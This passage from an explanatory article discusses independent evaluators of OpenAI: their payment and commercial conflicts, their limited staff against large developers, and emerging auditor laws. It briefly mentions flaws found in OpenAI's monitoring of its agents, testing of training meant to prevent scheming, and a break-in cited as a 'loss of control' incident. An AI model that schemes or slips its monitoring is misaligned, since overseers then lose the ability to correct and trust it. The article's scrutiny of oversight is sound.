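The four assessments have another gap, which thezvi points out. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

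### Payment and commercial ties

Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and workspace. METR has also declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. OpenAI says its assessors' pay doesn't depend on their results, according to a summary of OpenAI's policy by Stan Ventures, a marketing company.

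That rule prevents the crudest pressure, but a paid evaluator may still want to be hired again. Banks and manufacturers also pay their auditors, and regulators try to control the resulting conflict of interest with independence rules. Evaluators who accept payment can reply that evaluation is expensive and that developers should pay for checks on products they profit from. Donors can also have interests in the results.

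An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer still depends on it for access, and might not be invited back after publishing a damning report. The risk of losing access may put more pressure on METR than a fee would, since much of its value to donors and governments comes from that access. A developer is less able to use access as leverage if evaluators can publish what they asked for and what it refused, as Transluce can.

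Some evaluators have larger commercial interests. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire might still sell to OpenAI one day, it has a reason to stay on good terms. Accenture, Faculty's parent company, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it benefits when Anthropic's products sell. Apollo gives its employees equity and offers a monitoring product called Watcher. It has also helped OpenAI test training methods meant to prevent scheming, so it may now be assessing models shaped by those methods.

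None of this shows that an evaluator has softened a finding, and Apollo has publicly criticised OpenAI during its own pilot. But readers need to know about a conflict to allow for it. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Mother Jones, one of the programme's strongest critics, also discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

### Can small teams check large companies?

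METR has secured roughly $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. At $400,000 per person a year, near the middle of the range it advertises for evaluation engineers, $71 million would pay 60 people for about three years, not counting computing and other costs. For METR, at least, lack of access may now limit the work more than lack of money.

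The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, noted that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. If every major developer admitted a team like Apollo's for each new model, these organisations would soon run out of experienced people. Open Philanthropy expects access to become harder to get as developers tighten security, unless someone designs better technical systems and audit procedures.

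A small team can find important problems if it has a narrow target and good access. Two researchers found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. Showing that a company has no serious flaws is much harder, because the evaluators would have to check every system in which one might exist. If all six of Apollo's evaluators work full time, they will have about 500 working days between them, compared with at most 18 on site for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. The 500 days should be enough to study Apollo's four questions in some depth, but not to inspect everything that thousands of agents do inside OpenAI.

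Evaluators could cover more ground by using AI agents, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but they would need time to check the agents' work. They could also rely on the developer's internal evaluations and test only a sample of them, much as Transluce's pilot does. If OpenAI's own tests prove thorough, outsiders can reasonably rely on them for more of the routine work.

### What the law requires

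All the access described so far has been voluntary, but governments can sometimes compel companies to provide evidence. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In such a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, though usually long after the harm.

States are also beginning to regulate auditors themselves, through Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The 2025 text of the California bill would require AI auditors to register with a state agency before doing the audits it covers, and would let people report auditors' misconduct to the agency. Such a register would make auditors more accountable, but it wouldn't give them a right to read a developer's Slack messages or talk to its staff.
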